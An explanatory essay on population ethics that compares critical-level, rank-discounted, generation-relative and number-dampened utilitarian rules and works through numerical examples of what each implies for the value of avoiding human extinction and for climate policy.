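# Critical-level and rank-discounted population principles and the value of avoiding extinction

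## Comparing populations of different sizes: the critical-level principle

Population ethics asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people live. Both moral philosophers and welfare economists, who judge outcomes by how well people fare in them, study this question. Human extinction is the most extreme case. If humanity died out this century instead of lasting another million years, most of the people who would otherwise have lived would never exist. Since the 1980s, economists have worked out exact rules for ranking such outcomes, and each rule has implications for how bad extinction would be.

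The rules use one number per person, lifetime well-being, which measures how good a person's whole life is for them. Zero represents a neutral life, which Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, define as one that is as good, for the person living it, as a life without any experiences. A life is worth living if its well-being is above zero, and not worth living if it is below. They also hold that nobody gains by coming into existence, because nobody would otherwise have missed out. A world with an extra happy person may still be better than a world without her, but this judgement compares the two worlds and does not imply that existing benefits her.

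Each person's score has to cover their whole life. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) points out that a rule that scored each year separately could favour killing people whose remaining years fell below some standard. Scoring whole lives avoids this problem, because killing someone only lowers the score of a person who exists either way.

A social ordering is a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes. A ranking is complete if, of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good, and consistent if A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's lifetime well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. The two always agree when the population size is fixed, but they can disagree when it varies. For example, adding a person with a lifetime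 well-being of 3 to a population averaging 10 raises the total but lowers the average.

Average utilitarianism has few defenders. If two people have well-being 6 and −14, their average is −4. Adding a third person at −2, whose life is not worth living, raises the average and so counts as an improvement. Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022) note in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation* that the rule also ranks one excellent generation followed by nobody above a long history of generations that are very slightly less excellent.

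Either rule can give priority to the worse off by adding up g(well-being) instead of well-being itself, where the transformation g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0. If g is concave, it rises more slowly at higher levels of well-being, so a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. For example, g could double negative numbers and leave positive ones unchanged. If g is the identity, the rule simply adds up well-being.

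Total utilitarianism faces a famous difficulty because it implies that for any population with excellent lives, some larger population with lives barely worth living is better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. For example, ten billion people at well-being 100 have a total well-being of one trillion. One trillion people at well-being 1 have the same total, so adding one more such person makes the larger population better under total utilitarianism.

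A catastrophe that killed everyone would shorten the lives of people already alive and prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later. Smaller disasters do both too. In the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, around 35 million people starved and perhaps 40 million births never happened, according to Angus Deaton's figures, cited by Kuruc and colleagues. Economists know roughly how to count the 35 million deaths. Whether the 40 million missing births count as a loss at all is much less settled, and in the case of extinction the corresponding number could be in the trillions. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early; the difference from extinction is that others will outlive them.

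The loss from extinction is the value of a history in which humanity continues minus the value of the same history cut short. Both histories share the actual past, so the loss does not measure whether human history as a whole has been worthwhile. Under the rule in use, extinction is worse than continuation if the loss is positive and better if it is negative.

### The formula and the case for it

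Total utilitarianism puts two thresholds at the same point: the level above which a life is good for the person living it, and the level above which an extra life makes the world better. Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, pulled them apart. Their principle has a critical level c, the well-being at which adding a person, with everyone else unaffected, makes the outcome neither better nor worse. If n people ever live, with well-being u₁ to uₙ, the value of the outcome is

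V = [g(u₁) − g(c)] + [g(u₂) − g(c)] + … + [g(uₙ) − g(c)].

The principle's full name is critical-level generalized utilitarianism, shortened here to critical-level utilitarianism. When g is the identity function, the value of a population is the number of people times the amount by which their average wellbeing exceeds c. If c is also zero, the principle becomes total utilitarianism.

The best argument for the formula comes from an axiom in Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), *Intertemporal Population Ethics*. The axiom, independence of the utilities of the dead, says that a choice made now should not depend on how well off people were whose lives are already over. Their 2001 paper illustrates it with a family. A parent has a disabled child and can either spend extra resources on that child, which leaves the parent at 6 and the child at 5, or have a second child instead, which leaves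 the parent at 6, the first child at 0 and the second at 6. The population also includes Euclid, who is long dead. If Euclid's well-being was 4, average utilitarianism favours the one-child outcome, by 5 to 4. If it was −10, the averages become 1/3 and 1/2, and the two-child outcome wins. It is hard to believe that the parent's choice should depend on Euclid's well-being. Under critical-level utilitarianism, Euclid adds the same amount to the value of both outcomes, so he does not affect their ranking. With c at 2, the family contributes 7 with one child and 6 with two, so the one-child outcome is better.

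The axiom itself covers only the dead, but together with the Pareto principle it extends to all unaffected people, such as the inhabitants of a distant space colony that has lost contact with Earth. Under the Pareto principle, two outcomes are equally good if the same people live in both and fare equally well, regardless of when they are born. An unaffected person's life can therefore be moved into the past without changing the value of either outcome, so whatever holds for Euclid also holds for that person.

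*Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) proves that independence from unaffected people leads to a single critical level. Suppose that for one particular population, adding a person at well-being level c makes things neither better nor worse. If a second population also exists, its members are unaffected, so the addition is still neutral. It remains neutral if the first population is then removed, since its members are unaffected too. Adding a person at c to the second population is therefore neutral, whatever that population's size or its members' levels of well-being. Together with continuity (no sudden jumps in the ranking) and anonymity (it makes no difference who has which level of well-being), this leaves critical-level utilitarianism as the only possible social ordering. Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber avoid this result by giving up independence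 in order to give less weight to the better off.

The same framework rules out discounting by date, which gives a life less weight merely because it comes later. One person could be born in 2100 in one outcome and in 2200 in another, for example from a frozen embryo. If she and everyone else fare equally well in both, the Pareto principle implies that the outcomes are equally good, but discounting would make the one with the later birth worse. Under certainty, then, a life in the year 50,000 counts as much as a life today, though Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996), in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, allow that something resembling discounting may be appropriate under uncertainty.

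### What the formula implies for extinction

The formula is a general tool for population questions, and its consequences for extinction are inferences from it, not claims of its inventors. They follow by subtraction. People who died before the catastrophe have the same well-being in both histories and cancel. People alive when it strikes also exist in both, so for them g(c) cancels and what remains is the difference between a full life and a shortened one. Only the people who would have come later bring c into the sum:

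loss from extinction = Σ [g(full life) − g(shortened life)] over people then alive + Σ [g(u) − g(c)] over later people.

So the critical level never makes it good to cut a life short. Blackorby and colleagues stress in their 1996 paper that a positive c distinguishes killing from preventing existence, and that once someone is alive, all of their well-being counts.

Suppose a future contains one trillion people, each at well-being 5, and g is the identity function. Leaving aside those alive at the time, the future's value depends on c as follows.

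| Critical level c | One trillion future people | Ten trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 trillion | 50 trillion |
| 3 | 2 trillion | 20 trillion |
| 6 | −1 trillion | −10 trillion |

Raising c from 0 to 3 removes more than half of the loss. The loss reaches zero at c = 5, the well-being of the people in question, and becomes a gain at c = 6. Unless c is exactly 5, ten times as many people means ten times the loss or gain, with no upper limit.

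The deaths themselves make little difference to the total at this scale. If eight billion living people each lost 10 units in the catastrophe, that would add 80 billion to the loss. With c at 6, the total would still be −920 billion, so the principle would still favour extinction.

If g is concave, the sign also depends on inequality. One possible family, given in the 1996 paper, is g(u) = 1 − e^(−γu), where a larger γ means more aversion to inequality. Suppose γ is 0.2 and half of the trillion live at 0 and half at 10. The average is still 5, but this future is only as good as one in which everybody has about 2.8. A critical level of 3 is then high enough to make the net value of survival negative.

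The value of avoiding extinction also depends on which future beings count. Mogensen argues that if c is high enough to deal with the repugnant conclusion, most non-human animals probably live below it, even if their lives are worth living. Each such life then makes the world worse, so the human tendency to wipe out wild animals becomes a much weaker reason against human survival. Blackorby and colleagues had envisaged a separate critical level for each species. Mogensen replies that this brings back the repugnant conclusion, because if the level for ants were zero, enough ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any human population. He makes a similar point about Robin Hanson's imagined economy of copied human minds, many of which would run for only minutes or hours. A total utilitarian might welcome such a future, but with a positive c it could be a moral catastrophe.

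### The dilemma in choosing c

The principle's implications now depend on c, and every value of c has a drawback. If c is zero, the repugnant conclusion follows. The argument for zero is the mere addition principle, on which adding a life worth living never makes things worse. This principle sounds almost undeniable, but it implies the repugnant conclusion by itself if the ranking is complete and doesn't favour inequality. Blackorby and colleagues prove this in their 2005 paper from a slightly stronger premise. The argument can be illustrated with ten people at wellbeing level 100. Adding 990 people at level 1 makes things no worse. The thousand people now average 1.99, and giving each of them exactly 1.99 is no worse either. Raising everyone to 2 is better. A thousand people at 2 are therefore better than ten at 100, and the same steps work from any starting point.

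A positive c blocks the argument at its second step because adding lives between zero and c makes the outcome worse, which violates mere addition. A further consequence is the weak repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some larger population with lives just above c is better. Blackorby and colleagues accept this. They want c set at a level where a life is good by a substantial standard, and they cite the philosopher James Griffin's suggestion of a life with room for beauty, deep relationships and some accomplishment. If c is set there, they say, adding people above it must be an improvement.

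The other consequence is harder to accept. With c at 3, a person at well-being 1 contributes −2. A million people in torment, at −100 each, contribute −103 million altogether, and 52 million people at 1 contribute −104 million. The 52 million lives worth living come out worse than the million terrible ones. This is the very sadistic conclusion: for any population of terrible lives, a large enough population of lives that are good but below c is worse. (The ordinary sadistic conclusion, due to Gustaf Arrhenius, is weaker. It requires only that adding some bad lives can be better than adding some good ones.)

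In 2001 Blackorby and colleagues accepted the very sadistic conclusion, which they called simply "sadistic", and gave two reasons. First, the principle counts adding lives below c as a change for the worse, so enough of them must outweigh anything. Second, if any available outcome has average well-being above c, the best outcome will be one of those, so the sadistic comparisons never affect the choice. They also proved that no social ordering can meet their basic conditions and the independence requirement, keep critical levels non-negative, and avoid both the repugnant and the very sadistic conclusion.

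The first reason mostly restates the principle. The second is a good one, and it shows when the objection matters for extinction. If future people would live above c, the formula counts extinction as a loss, and the sadistic comparisons don't affect that verdict. They matter when future people would live below c and the formula ranks extinction as better. With c at 6, the trillion people at 5 score −1 trillion, while a future of one billion people in torment at −100 scores only −106 billion and so ranks higher. Anyone who finds that ranking absurd has reason to distrust the claim that extinction is better than the first future, because both results come from subtracting c from each person's welfare.

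The repugnant conclusion is a weaker objection to the verdict at c = 0. It concerns trade-offs between the number of lives and their quality, and one can reject it while agreeing that losing a trillion lives well worth living would be terrible. It does count against some claims about how large a loss is. Total utilitarianism makes the loss of a quadrillion lives at welfare level 0.01 twice as bad as the loss of a trillion lives at level 5, and someone who rejects the repugnant conclusion has no reason to accept this comparison. Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson doubt that the objection can select a rule at all, because they argue that every plausible ordering has repugnant implications in some cases.

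### A range of critical levels

The philosopher John Broome put the dilemma another way. If c is low, many mediocre lives can outweigh excellent ones, and if c is high, creating satisfactory lives counts as bad. In response, Blackorby and colleagues proposed in 1996 using a range of critical levels instead of one. When populations differ in size, their rule counts one outcome as better than another only if it is better for every c in the range. If the result depends on which c is used, the rule does not rank the pair, so the ranking is incomplete.

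Again by inference, a range from 3 to 6 allows three results when a future is compared with extinction. A future with a trillion people at 7 is better than extinction, because the formula gives it a value between 1 trillion and 4 trillion. A future with a trillion people at 2 is worse. One with a trillion people at 5 is neither better nor worse, because its value ranges from −1 trillion to 2 trillion.

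Nor is it equally good. If it were, raising everyone from 5 to 5.1 would make it better than extinction, but it does not, because the top of the range still gives a negative figure. Including the 80 billion for eight billion shortened lives makes the loss from extinction range from 2.08 trillion to −920 billion, so even the killing of everyone alive is not enough to make extinction the worse outcome.

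*Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2025) generalises the idea by keeping one critical level but requiring the difference in value between two outcomes to reach a threshold before one counts as better. The threshold may depend on the difference in population size, and a range of critical levels is the case in which it grows in proportion to that difference. For example, the range from 3 to 6 is equivalent to a critical level of 4.5 with a threshold of 1.5 per additional person. The trillion people at 5 then add half a trillion in value, which is less than the required 1.5 trillion.

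The paper also considers thresholds that stay constant regardless of population size. If the threshold is fixed at, say, 100 billion, a sum of half a trillion exceeds it, so the same future is now better than extinction. As the number of future people grows, the threshold per person approaches zero, and eventually only futures almost exactly at the critical level remain unranked. But ranking more futures also brings back the earlier objection that, if c is positive, adding enough lives with welfare between zero and c pushes the sum below any fixed threshold and so makes things worse.

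The results of Bossert and colleagues imply that a range of critical levels avoids both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions and respects mere addition if it begins at or below zero and ends above it. It does so by leaving some populations unranked. With a range from 0 to 6, the 52 million people at 1 are no longer worse than the million in torment, but they are not better either. Every future in which everyone's wellbeing is between 0 and 6 is also unranked against extinction, however many people it holds.

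Kuruc and colleagues regard this failure to rank populations as disqualifying. Nearly every policy changes how many people will ever live, so we could say almost nothing about policy without comparing populations of different sizes. Their starkest example of a comparison we must be able to make is extinction tomorrow. This argument works against refusing all such comparisons, but a bounded range still implies that extinction is worse than survival whenever future lives would be good enough. The disagreement is therefore over how wide the range should be.

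Blackorby and colleagues also describe a practical difficulty, which they credit to Peter Hammond. Suppose that a society can secure a trillion future lives at 5.5, or wait and later choose between extinction and the same trillion lives at 5. With a range from 3 to 6, the principle doesn't rank either future against extinction, so it gives the society no reason not to wait. Once the society has waited, the principle gives it no reason not to choose the lives at 5, which is a worse outcome than the lives at 5.5 it could have had. The society can avoid this by picking one critical level within the range and following it throughout, but then it again has to choose a single value for c.

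## Dasgupta on population, and discounting for the risk of extinction

Partha Dasgupta, an economist at Cambridge, thinks nobody can justify a positive critical level. His essay "Birth and Death" appeared as a working paper in 2016 and then as the centrepiece of his book *Time and the Generations* (2019). Suppose the critical level c is 3 and a couple could have a child who would live at 2.9, with nobody else worse off. The critical-level principle implies that the birth would make things worse. According to Pfeiffer and Šteko's (2022) review, *Partha Dasgupta: Time and the Generations*, Dasgupta objects that the parents would have no good reason not to have the child, because the child's life would be good.

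This will not persuade Blackorby and colleagues, who already hold that a life can be good for the person living it without making the world better. In *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, the economist Eric Maskin partly defends critical levels. He writes that a parent wants her children's lives to be really good, and so may choose to have children only if they would live above some level. He considers this a narrow exception. The parent's wish explains why she might decline to have the child at 2.9, but not why the child's existence would make the world worse.

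### The Genesis Problem

Dasgupta's larger complaint is about who is supposed to be choosing. In what he calls the Genesis Problem, somebody outside the world decides, once and from nothing, how many people will exist. The world has a fixed stock of resources and N identical people, who share its output equally. Each consumes c̃ (output divided by N) and has well-being U(c̃), where U rises more and more slowly as consumption grows. A total utilitarian picks the N that makes N × U(c̃) as large as possible. At the best N,

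U(c̃) = U′(c̃) × (c̃ − output added by one more person).

The left side is the newcomer's own well-being, and the right side is what everyone else loses because the newcomer consumes more than he or she produces. Dasgupta calls this condition the Sidgwick–Meade rule. Suppose output is 100 regardless of population, and U(c̃) = 1 − 1/c̃, so that a life is neutral at a consumption of 1. The best population is then 50, with each person consuming 2 and having a well-being of 0.5, halfway between a neutral life and the function's upper limit. The more sharply U flattens out, the closer the best outcome comes to a huge population with well-being just above zero.

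Average utilitarianism does worse here, because if each extra worker adds less than the one before, average consumption keeps rising as the population shrinks, and the ideal population is zero. Maskin replied that a larger population allows more division of labour, which raises output per head until resources run short. With that change, the average view recommends a positive population, though a much smaller one than the total view does. Dasgupta accepted the correction but still rejected the average view, because it implies that a person with a good life should not be created if they would be even slightly worse off than everyone else.

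Nobody has ever faced the Genesis Problem, because the people who decide how many others will live are already alive, have plans and children of their own, and will share the world's resources with anyone they create. Dasgupta borrows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea of an agent-centred prerogative, which permits a person to give her own interests more weight than an impartial observer would, and applies it to a whole generation.

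### Giving potential people less weight

The resulting view is generation-relative utilitarianism. In its simplest version, a living generation of N₀ people chooses how many children, N₁, to have. Only the parents produce anything, but everyone shares the output equally. The parents maximise

N₀ U(c̃) + μ N₁ U(c̃),

where μ is a weight between 0 and 1. If μ is 1, the formula is total utilitarianism again. The parents apply the lower weight only when deciding whether to create someone. DesRoches, in his review *Partha Dasgupta. Time and the Generations*, quotes a passage in which Dasgupta makes this explicit: potential parents give full weight to the children they already have, and know that they will want to share equally with any new ones.

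Ten parents with the output and well-being function of the earlier example would choose as follows.

| Weight μ on potential people | Children | Consumption per person | Well-being per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 2.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.90 |

A lower weight gives a smaller and richer population, which is what Dasgupta wants. At 0.1 the parents have no children, because a first child would reduce the ten parents' combined well-being by slightly more than a tenth of the child's own. On this view, voluntary extinction is therefore the right choice in this toy world. The full model is less stark, since children grow up to produce output and choose the size of the next generation themselves, but the example shows that a low μ can make the end of humanity acceptable to the people who choose it.

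The size of μ therefore matters a lot, and Dasgupta's reasons for his figures are weak. He used 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.05, twenty potential people count as much as one living person. Robert Solow, who wrote the book's foreword, thought of his own children and grandchildren and doubted that anyone would discount them so heavily. Dasgupta conceded that he had worked backwards from population numbers and that the values were not intuitively natural. Pfeiffer and Šteko defend them with a study by Shane Frederick, in which people equated one life today with anywhere from about 45 lives a century from now to less than one, depending on how he put the question. But Frederick asked about saving lives, whereas μ is a weight on creating them.

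According to Cafaro's *What is the optimal human population?*, these weights lead Dasgupta to a best world population of between 0.5 and 5 billion. Dasgupta wants a smaller population partly because he thinks the present one is using up natural resources that later generations will need. A smaller population that lasts longer could therefore mean more people over the whole of history. If people live for 80 years, two billion at a time for 100,000 years makes 2.5 trillion lives, while ten billion at a time for 1,000 years makes only 125 billion.

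Critics have also called the view incoherent because its rankings change once the potential people exist. Suppose that two parents each live at 10 without a child, or at 9 with a child who lives at 6, and that μ is 0.05. Before the birth, childlessness scores 20 and having the child scores 18.3. After the birth, the child has full weight, so childlessness still scores 20 but having the child scores 24. Dasgupta replies in *Birth and Death* that this is a contradiction only for someone who insists on ranking outcomes from no particular standpoint, whereas his theory ranks them from the chooser's standpoint. The reply works, but it means that generation-relative utilitarianism supplies a different social ordering for each generation rather than a single one.

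Maskin asks why the prerogative should belong to a generation, when Scheffler's idea was that each individual may favour herself over everybody else. Under Scheffler's idea, a parent would give the weight μ to other living people as well as to potential ones, and would maximise [1 + μ(N₀ − 1 + N₁)] × U(c̃). With μ at 0.25, the ten parents of the example would want 38 or 39 children, compared with 25 on Dasgupta's version and 40 under total utilitarianism. In a population of billions, the chooser's extra weight would be negligible, and the result would be almost exactly total utilitarianism. Dasgupta's lower populations therefore depend on treating the living as a group with a claim against the unborn. Maskin does not propose to replace Dasgupta's formula, and he thinks the case for letting the living favour themselves is strong.

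### What the lower weight does to the loss from extinction

Because the formula covers only two generations, it doesn't specify how much grandchildren count. Everyone not yet born could get the same weight μ, or the weight could compound, so that children get μ, grandchildren μ², and so on.

Dasgupta's reasoning points to the first. He bases the lower weight on the difference between living and potential people, and a child not yet conceived is as much a potential person as a descendant in the year 3000. He also multiplies each generation's well-being by the probability that humanity survives long enough for that generation to exist, to keep the sum over an endless future finite. If μ compounded, the sum would normally be finite without these probabilities.

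The difference is very large for extinction. This example combines the earlier future of one trillion people at 5, divided into a hundred generations of ten billion, with a catastrophe in which each of eight billion living people loses 10 units. Dasgupta does not do this calculation; the figures follow from his formula with μ at 0.05, ignoring survival probabilities.

| | Deaths of the living | One trillion future people | Ten trillion future people |
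|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 80 billion | 5 trillion | 50 trillion |
| μ applied once | 80 billion | 250 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| μ compounding | 80 billion | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion |

If μ is applied only once, it reduces the loss of the future to a twentieth, but that loss still grows in proportion to the number of future people. If μ compounds with each generation, the whole future is worth about 5% of one generation, and extinction is bad almost entirely because it kills the people alive at the time.

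Multiplying by a positive μ also differs from subtracting a critical level because it never turns a good life into a bad one. A future of good lives therefore always counts in favour of survival, whereas with c at 6, a trillion lives at 5 count against it. When future lives are bad, the lower weight makes them less likely to outweigh the loss to the living. Suppose that the trillion would live at −1. Total utilitarianism then favours extinction by 920 billion. With μ applied once, the future counts for only −50 billion, so the 80 billion lost by the living makes extinction worse by 30 billion. Extinction becomes better only if future people average below −1.6.

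Dasgupta gives no such figures. He returned to the subject in *On Natural Capital* (2026), excerpted in Literary Hub as *The Repugnance of Human Extinction*. He grants that the loss from extinction consists of all the lives that would go unlived, but says we have no settled way to value it. He finds it cold to add up the missing well-being. He prefers an argument from Jonathan Schell, a journalist who wrote about nuclear war in the early 1980s, that our own lives lose value if nobody comes after us, because what we make and care about will not last. Schell's main example was the artist. Dasgupta extends it to parents, who hand down family stories, values and rituals. He concludes that each generation is a trustee of what it has inherited and owes it to the next. He adds that risks of our own making, such as climate change, are morally graver than asteroids, because we are responsible for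 them.

The loss that Schell describes falls on living people, so generation-relative utilitarianism would give it full weight. But the loss can't exceed the value that the prospect of successors adds to living people's lives, and a future of a million years may add little more than one of ten thousand. On this reading, Dasgupta has two reasons to avoid extinction, the loss to living people and the discounted value of future lives, and only the second grows with the number of future people.

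Both reasons depend on the standpoint of the living, and one may doubt that a whole society is entitled to reason from it. Most children born next year will be strangers to almost everyone alive, so a parent's partiality towards her own child seems a poor basis for public policy. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen defends partiality between generations at the level of the group. He argues that humanity as a whole stands in a closer relation to its next generation than to its remote descendants, and may care more about the next generation when it makes decisions as a community. If his argument succeeds, it supports a weight that keeps falling for more distant generations, which is closer to the compounding version of μ than to the one Dasgupta seems to hold.

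### Discounting only for the chance of extinction

Other economists reject this partiality. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern gave future people less weight only because they might never exist. He assumed a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century.

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, derive this practice from a thought experiment in which a chooser has an equal chance of being any person, provided that the person's generation comes to exist. The chooser would maximise expected total well-being, with each generation weighted by its probability of existing. This sum is finite if individual well-being has upper and lower limits and the expected number of people is finite. The second condition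 fails if, for example, the hazard rate stays at 0.1% while the population grows by 0.2% a year for ever, because the expected number of people is then infinite.

If humanity produces the same amount of well-being every year, a hazard rate of 0.1% a year makes the expected future worth about 1,000 years of well-being. A time discount rate of 1%, with no hazard, makes it worth about 100. Both rates enter the sum in the same way, but people can change only the hazard rate. Without time discounting, permanently halving the hazard rate doubles the value of the expected future to 2,000 years, and the value grows without limit as the hazard approaches zero. For someone who also discounts time at 1%, the future is worth about 91 years with the hazard and 100 without it, so permanently eliminating the risk of extinction would gain only about nine years' worth of well-being.

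Dasgupta combines a hazard rate with μ. If μ applies once and equals 0.05, the 1,000 years shrink to 50, apart from the part that people now alive will enjoy. That is less than the 1% discounter's figure, but halving the hazard rate still doubles the 50. Time discounting, which the Pareto principle already rules out under certainty, therefore lowers the value of reducing long-run risk much more than μ does.

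### Climate policy when warming can end humanity

The climate economists Aurélie Méjean, Antonin Pottier, Stéphane Zuber and Marc Fleurbaey include a hazard of this kind in their models in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (2020) and a further study in 2023. They compare carbon budgets, which are limits on humanity's total carbon dioxide emissions. A tighter budget reduces consumption now but also reduces warming. They do not discount welfare for being later in time. They assume a base extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which rises with each degree of warming.

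To rank the outcomes they use number-dampened utilitarianism:

V = n^α × [average g(well-being) − g(threshold)].

Here n is the number of people who ever live, and α, the population exponent, sets how much population size matters. At α = 0, only the average counts. At α = 1, the formula is the critical-level principle, with the threshold as its critical level, and becomes total utilitarianism if the threshold is zero. At α = 0.5, quadrupling the population at the same average doubles the value. The concavity of g reflects the other ethical parameter, inequality aversion.

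Suppose that α has an intermediate value of 0.5, that the threshold is zero, and that the 100 billion people who have lived so far and all future people have an average well-being of 5. The formula then implies that ten times as many future people make the loss from extinction about four times as large, so the loss has no upper limit but grows more slowly than the population. Extinction can also be better even if future lives would be good. If a trillion more people would instead average less than about 1.2, extinction is better, because they would lower the overall average by more than their numbers offset. If past people had averaged 1 instead of 5, that break-even point would be about 0.23. The well-being of the dead therefore affects the result, as it did in the earlier example of Euclid and the size of a family.

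Méjean and colleagues find that the more value a rule gives to large populations, the stricter the climate policy it supports. A higher α gives more weight to the people who would never live if humanity died out early.

Even a very small added hazard matters under such a rule. If each degree of warming added one in ten million to the annual risk of extinction, three degrees would shorten humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to about 999.7, a loss of some 110 days of everybody's life. Ordinary climate damage, by contrast, falls mostly on later generations whom the models assume to be richer than we are, and with high inequality aversion their lost consumption counts for little.

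When the risk of catastrophe is high, the choice of α matters less, because different ethical views converge on a strict climate policy.

The average view favours survival here because later generations are richer, so an early extinction would prevent the best-off people from existing and lower the average. But this support is limited in size and depends on later people being better off. If eight billion people have welfare 5 and all later people would have welfare 8, extinction lowers the average by less than 3, however many later people there would be. If the later people would have welfare 4, the average view favours extinction.

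Ethical views also agree at high hazards largely because those hazards are so large. If each degree of warming added 0.1% a year, three degrees would raise the total hazard from 0.1% to 0.4% and cut the expected future from 1,000 years to 250. At 1% per degree, it would fall to about 32 years. Few ethical views could favour high emissions at that level of risk. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how warming affects the probability of extinction. A government could use the models to work out how a given risk would affect climate policy, but not to estimate how large the risk is.

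They also allow only two outcomes, in which humanity either dies out or the population continues on its expected path. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), argue that lesser catastrophes can also reduce the population permanently. If each generation has a fixed number of children per person, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity leaves every later generation a tenth smaller. For a total utilitarian, if well-being per person is unchanged, this loses a tenth of the future's total value, so preventing ten such disasters is worth about as much as preventing one extinction. If land or other resources limit the population instead, it can grow back, and most of the long-run loss disappears. How much worse extinction is than a disaster that most people survive therefore depends partly on the demographic question of whether populations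 recover.

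## Asheim and Zuber: giving less weight to the better off

Dasgupta gives potential people less weight because they do not yet exist, and Stern discounts later generations only because they might never exist. The economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber discount people for being better off than others, whenever they live. Their rule, set out in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (2014), lines up everyone who ever lives from the worst off, at rank 1, to the best off, at rank n. The value of the outcome is

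V = β[g(u₁) − g(c)] + β²[g(u₂) − g(c)] + … + βⁿ[g(uₙ) − g(c)],

where u₁ is the well-being of the worst-off person, u₂ that of the next, and so on. The rank discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, the worst-off person has a weight of 0.9, the second 0.81 and the tenth about 0.35. The weights shrink so fast that they never add up to more than 9, however many people live. The rule's full name is rank-discounted critical-level generalized utilitarianism, or rank-discounted utilitarianism for short.

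### The case for the rule

Asheim and Zuber wanted to treat people equally whenever they are born, without demanding extreme sacrifices. Suppose one person, at 10, can give up one unit so that each of an endless line of later people, all at 20, gains a little. Total utilitarianism favours the sacrifice even if each gain is tiny, while a rule that counts only the worst-off person never allows it. Under their rule, with β at 0.9 and g the identity, the sacrifice lowers the weighted total by 0.9. The later people have a total weight of 8.1, so the sacrifice is worthwhile if each of them gains more than about 0.11.

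If every generation is better off than the one before, ranking people by well-being also ranks them by order of birth, so the rule works like ordinary time discounting. But if climate change makes a later generation worse off than the present one, that later generation gets more weight than people alive today.

The rule also avoids the dilemma over c, because the repugnant and very sadistic conclusions both require the effect of adding people to grow without limit, and here that effect is limited. With c at zero, one person at 100 has a value of 90, while people at 1 have a combined value below 9 however many there are, so the repugnant conclusion does not follow. With c at 3, people at 1 count negatively, but their combined value never falls below −18, while one person in torment at −100 has a value of −92.7, so the very sadistic conclusion does not follow either.

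Asheim and Zuber show, in a version of the Genesis Problem, that rank discounting favours smaller populations than the critical-level principle does. In the earlier example with a fixed output of 100, rank discounting with β = 0.9 and c = 0 recommends 21 people with a wellbeing of 0.79 each, while total utilitarianism recommends 50 people at 0.5.

### The axioms

Only this rule satisfies all seven of Asheim and Zuber's axioms, though critical-level utilitarianism satisfies the first six. The first two require a social ordering without sudden jumps. The third, the Suppes–Sen principle, applies to populations of equal size, whose members are matched by rank from worst off to best off. One population is better if each of its members is at least as well off as their counterpart and at least one is better off. It therefore doesn't matter who the people are or when they were born. Under the next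 two axioms, adding the same person to two populations doesn't change their ranking if she is the worst off in both, or if she is the best off in both and the populations are equal in size. Under the sixth, there is a critical level c, at or above zero, such that adding a person at c makes a population neither better nor worse, provided that nobody else is above c.

The seventh axiom, existence of egalitarian equivalence, is the new one. It says that if outcome A is better than outcome B, there is some level z such that arbitrarily large populations in which everyone lives at z rank between A and B. For example, suppose A has a value of 58.6 and B a value of 45, with β at 0.9 and c at zero. As a population at 6 grows, its value approaches 54 but never exceeds it, so 6 can serve as z. Under total utilitarianism no level can serve as z, because any population at a positive level overtakes A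 once it is large enough, and populations at or below zero never reach B. The axiom therefore limits how much difference adding people at any one level can make.

Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Additively-separable and rank-discounted variable-population social welfare functions*, examine what this axiom implies on its own. It does not quite exclude the repugnant conclusion, because a rule that used the average for odd-sized populations and the total for even-sized ones would satisfy the axiom. To exclude such rules, they add two mild conditions: if having more people at some level is better, having still more is not worse, and extra people at or below zero never make a uniform population better. Together with these conditions, the Suppes–Sen principle and consistency, the seventh axiom rules out the repugnant conclusion. Average utilitarianism also meets all these conditions, so avoiding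 the repugnant conclusion in this way does not require discounting by rank.

They also point out that the limit applies to bad lives. With β at 0.9 and c at zero, ten people at −10 have a total value of −58.6, while any number of people at −6 have a total value above −54. The principle therefore ranks a trillion lives at −6 above ten at −10.

In their second result, Spears and Stefánsson replace the seventh axiom with same-number independence, under which the ranking of two equal-sized groups does not depend on who else exists. Together with the other six axioms, it yields critical-level utilitarianism. Rank discounting violates this independence. Suppose one policy leaves two people at 1 and 10, and another at 3 and 7. With β at 0.9, the first policy scores 9.0 and the second 8.4, so the first is better. If ten strangers also exist at 5, unaffected by either policy, the better-off person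 moves from rank 2 to rank 12. That person's weight falls from 0.81 to 0.28, and the second policy becomes better. Policy analysts normally assume that this cannot happen, since they don't estimate how many people lived in the past or how well they lived.

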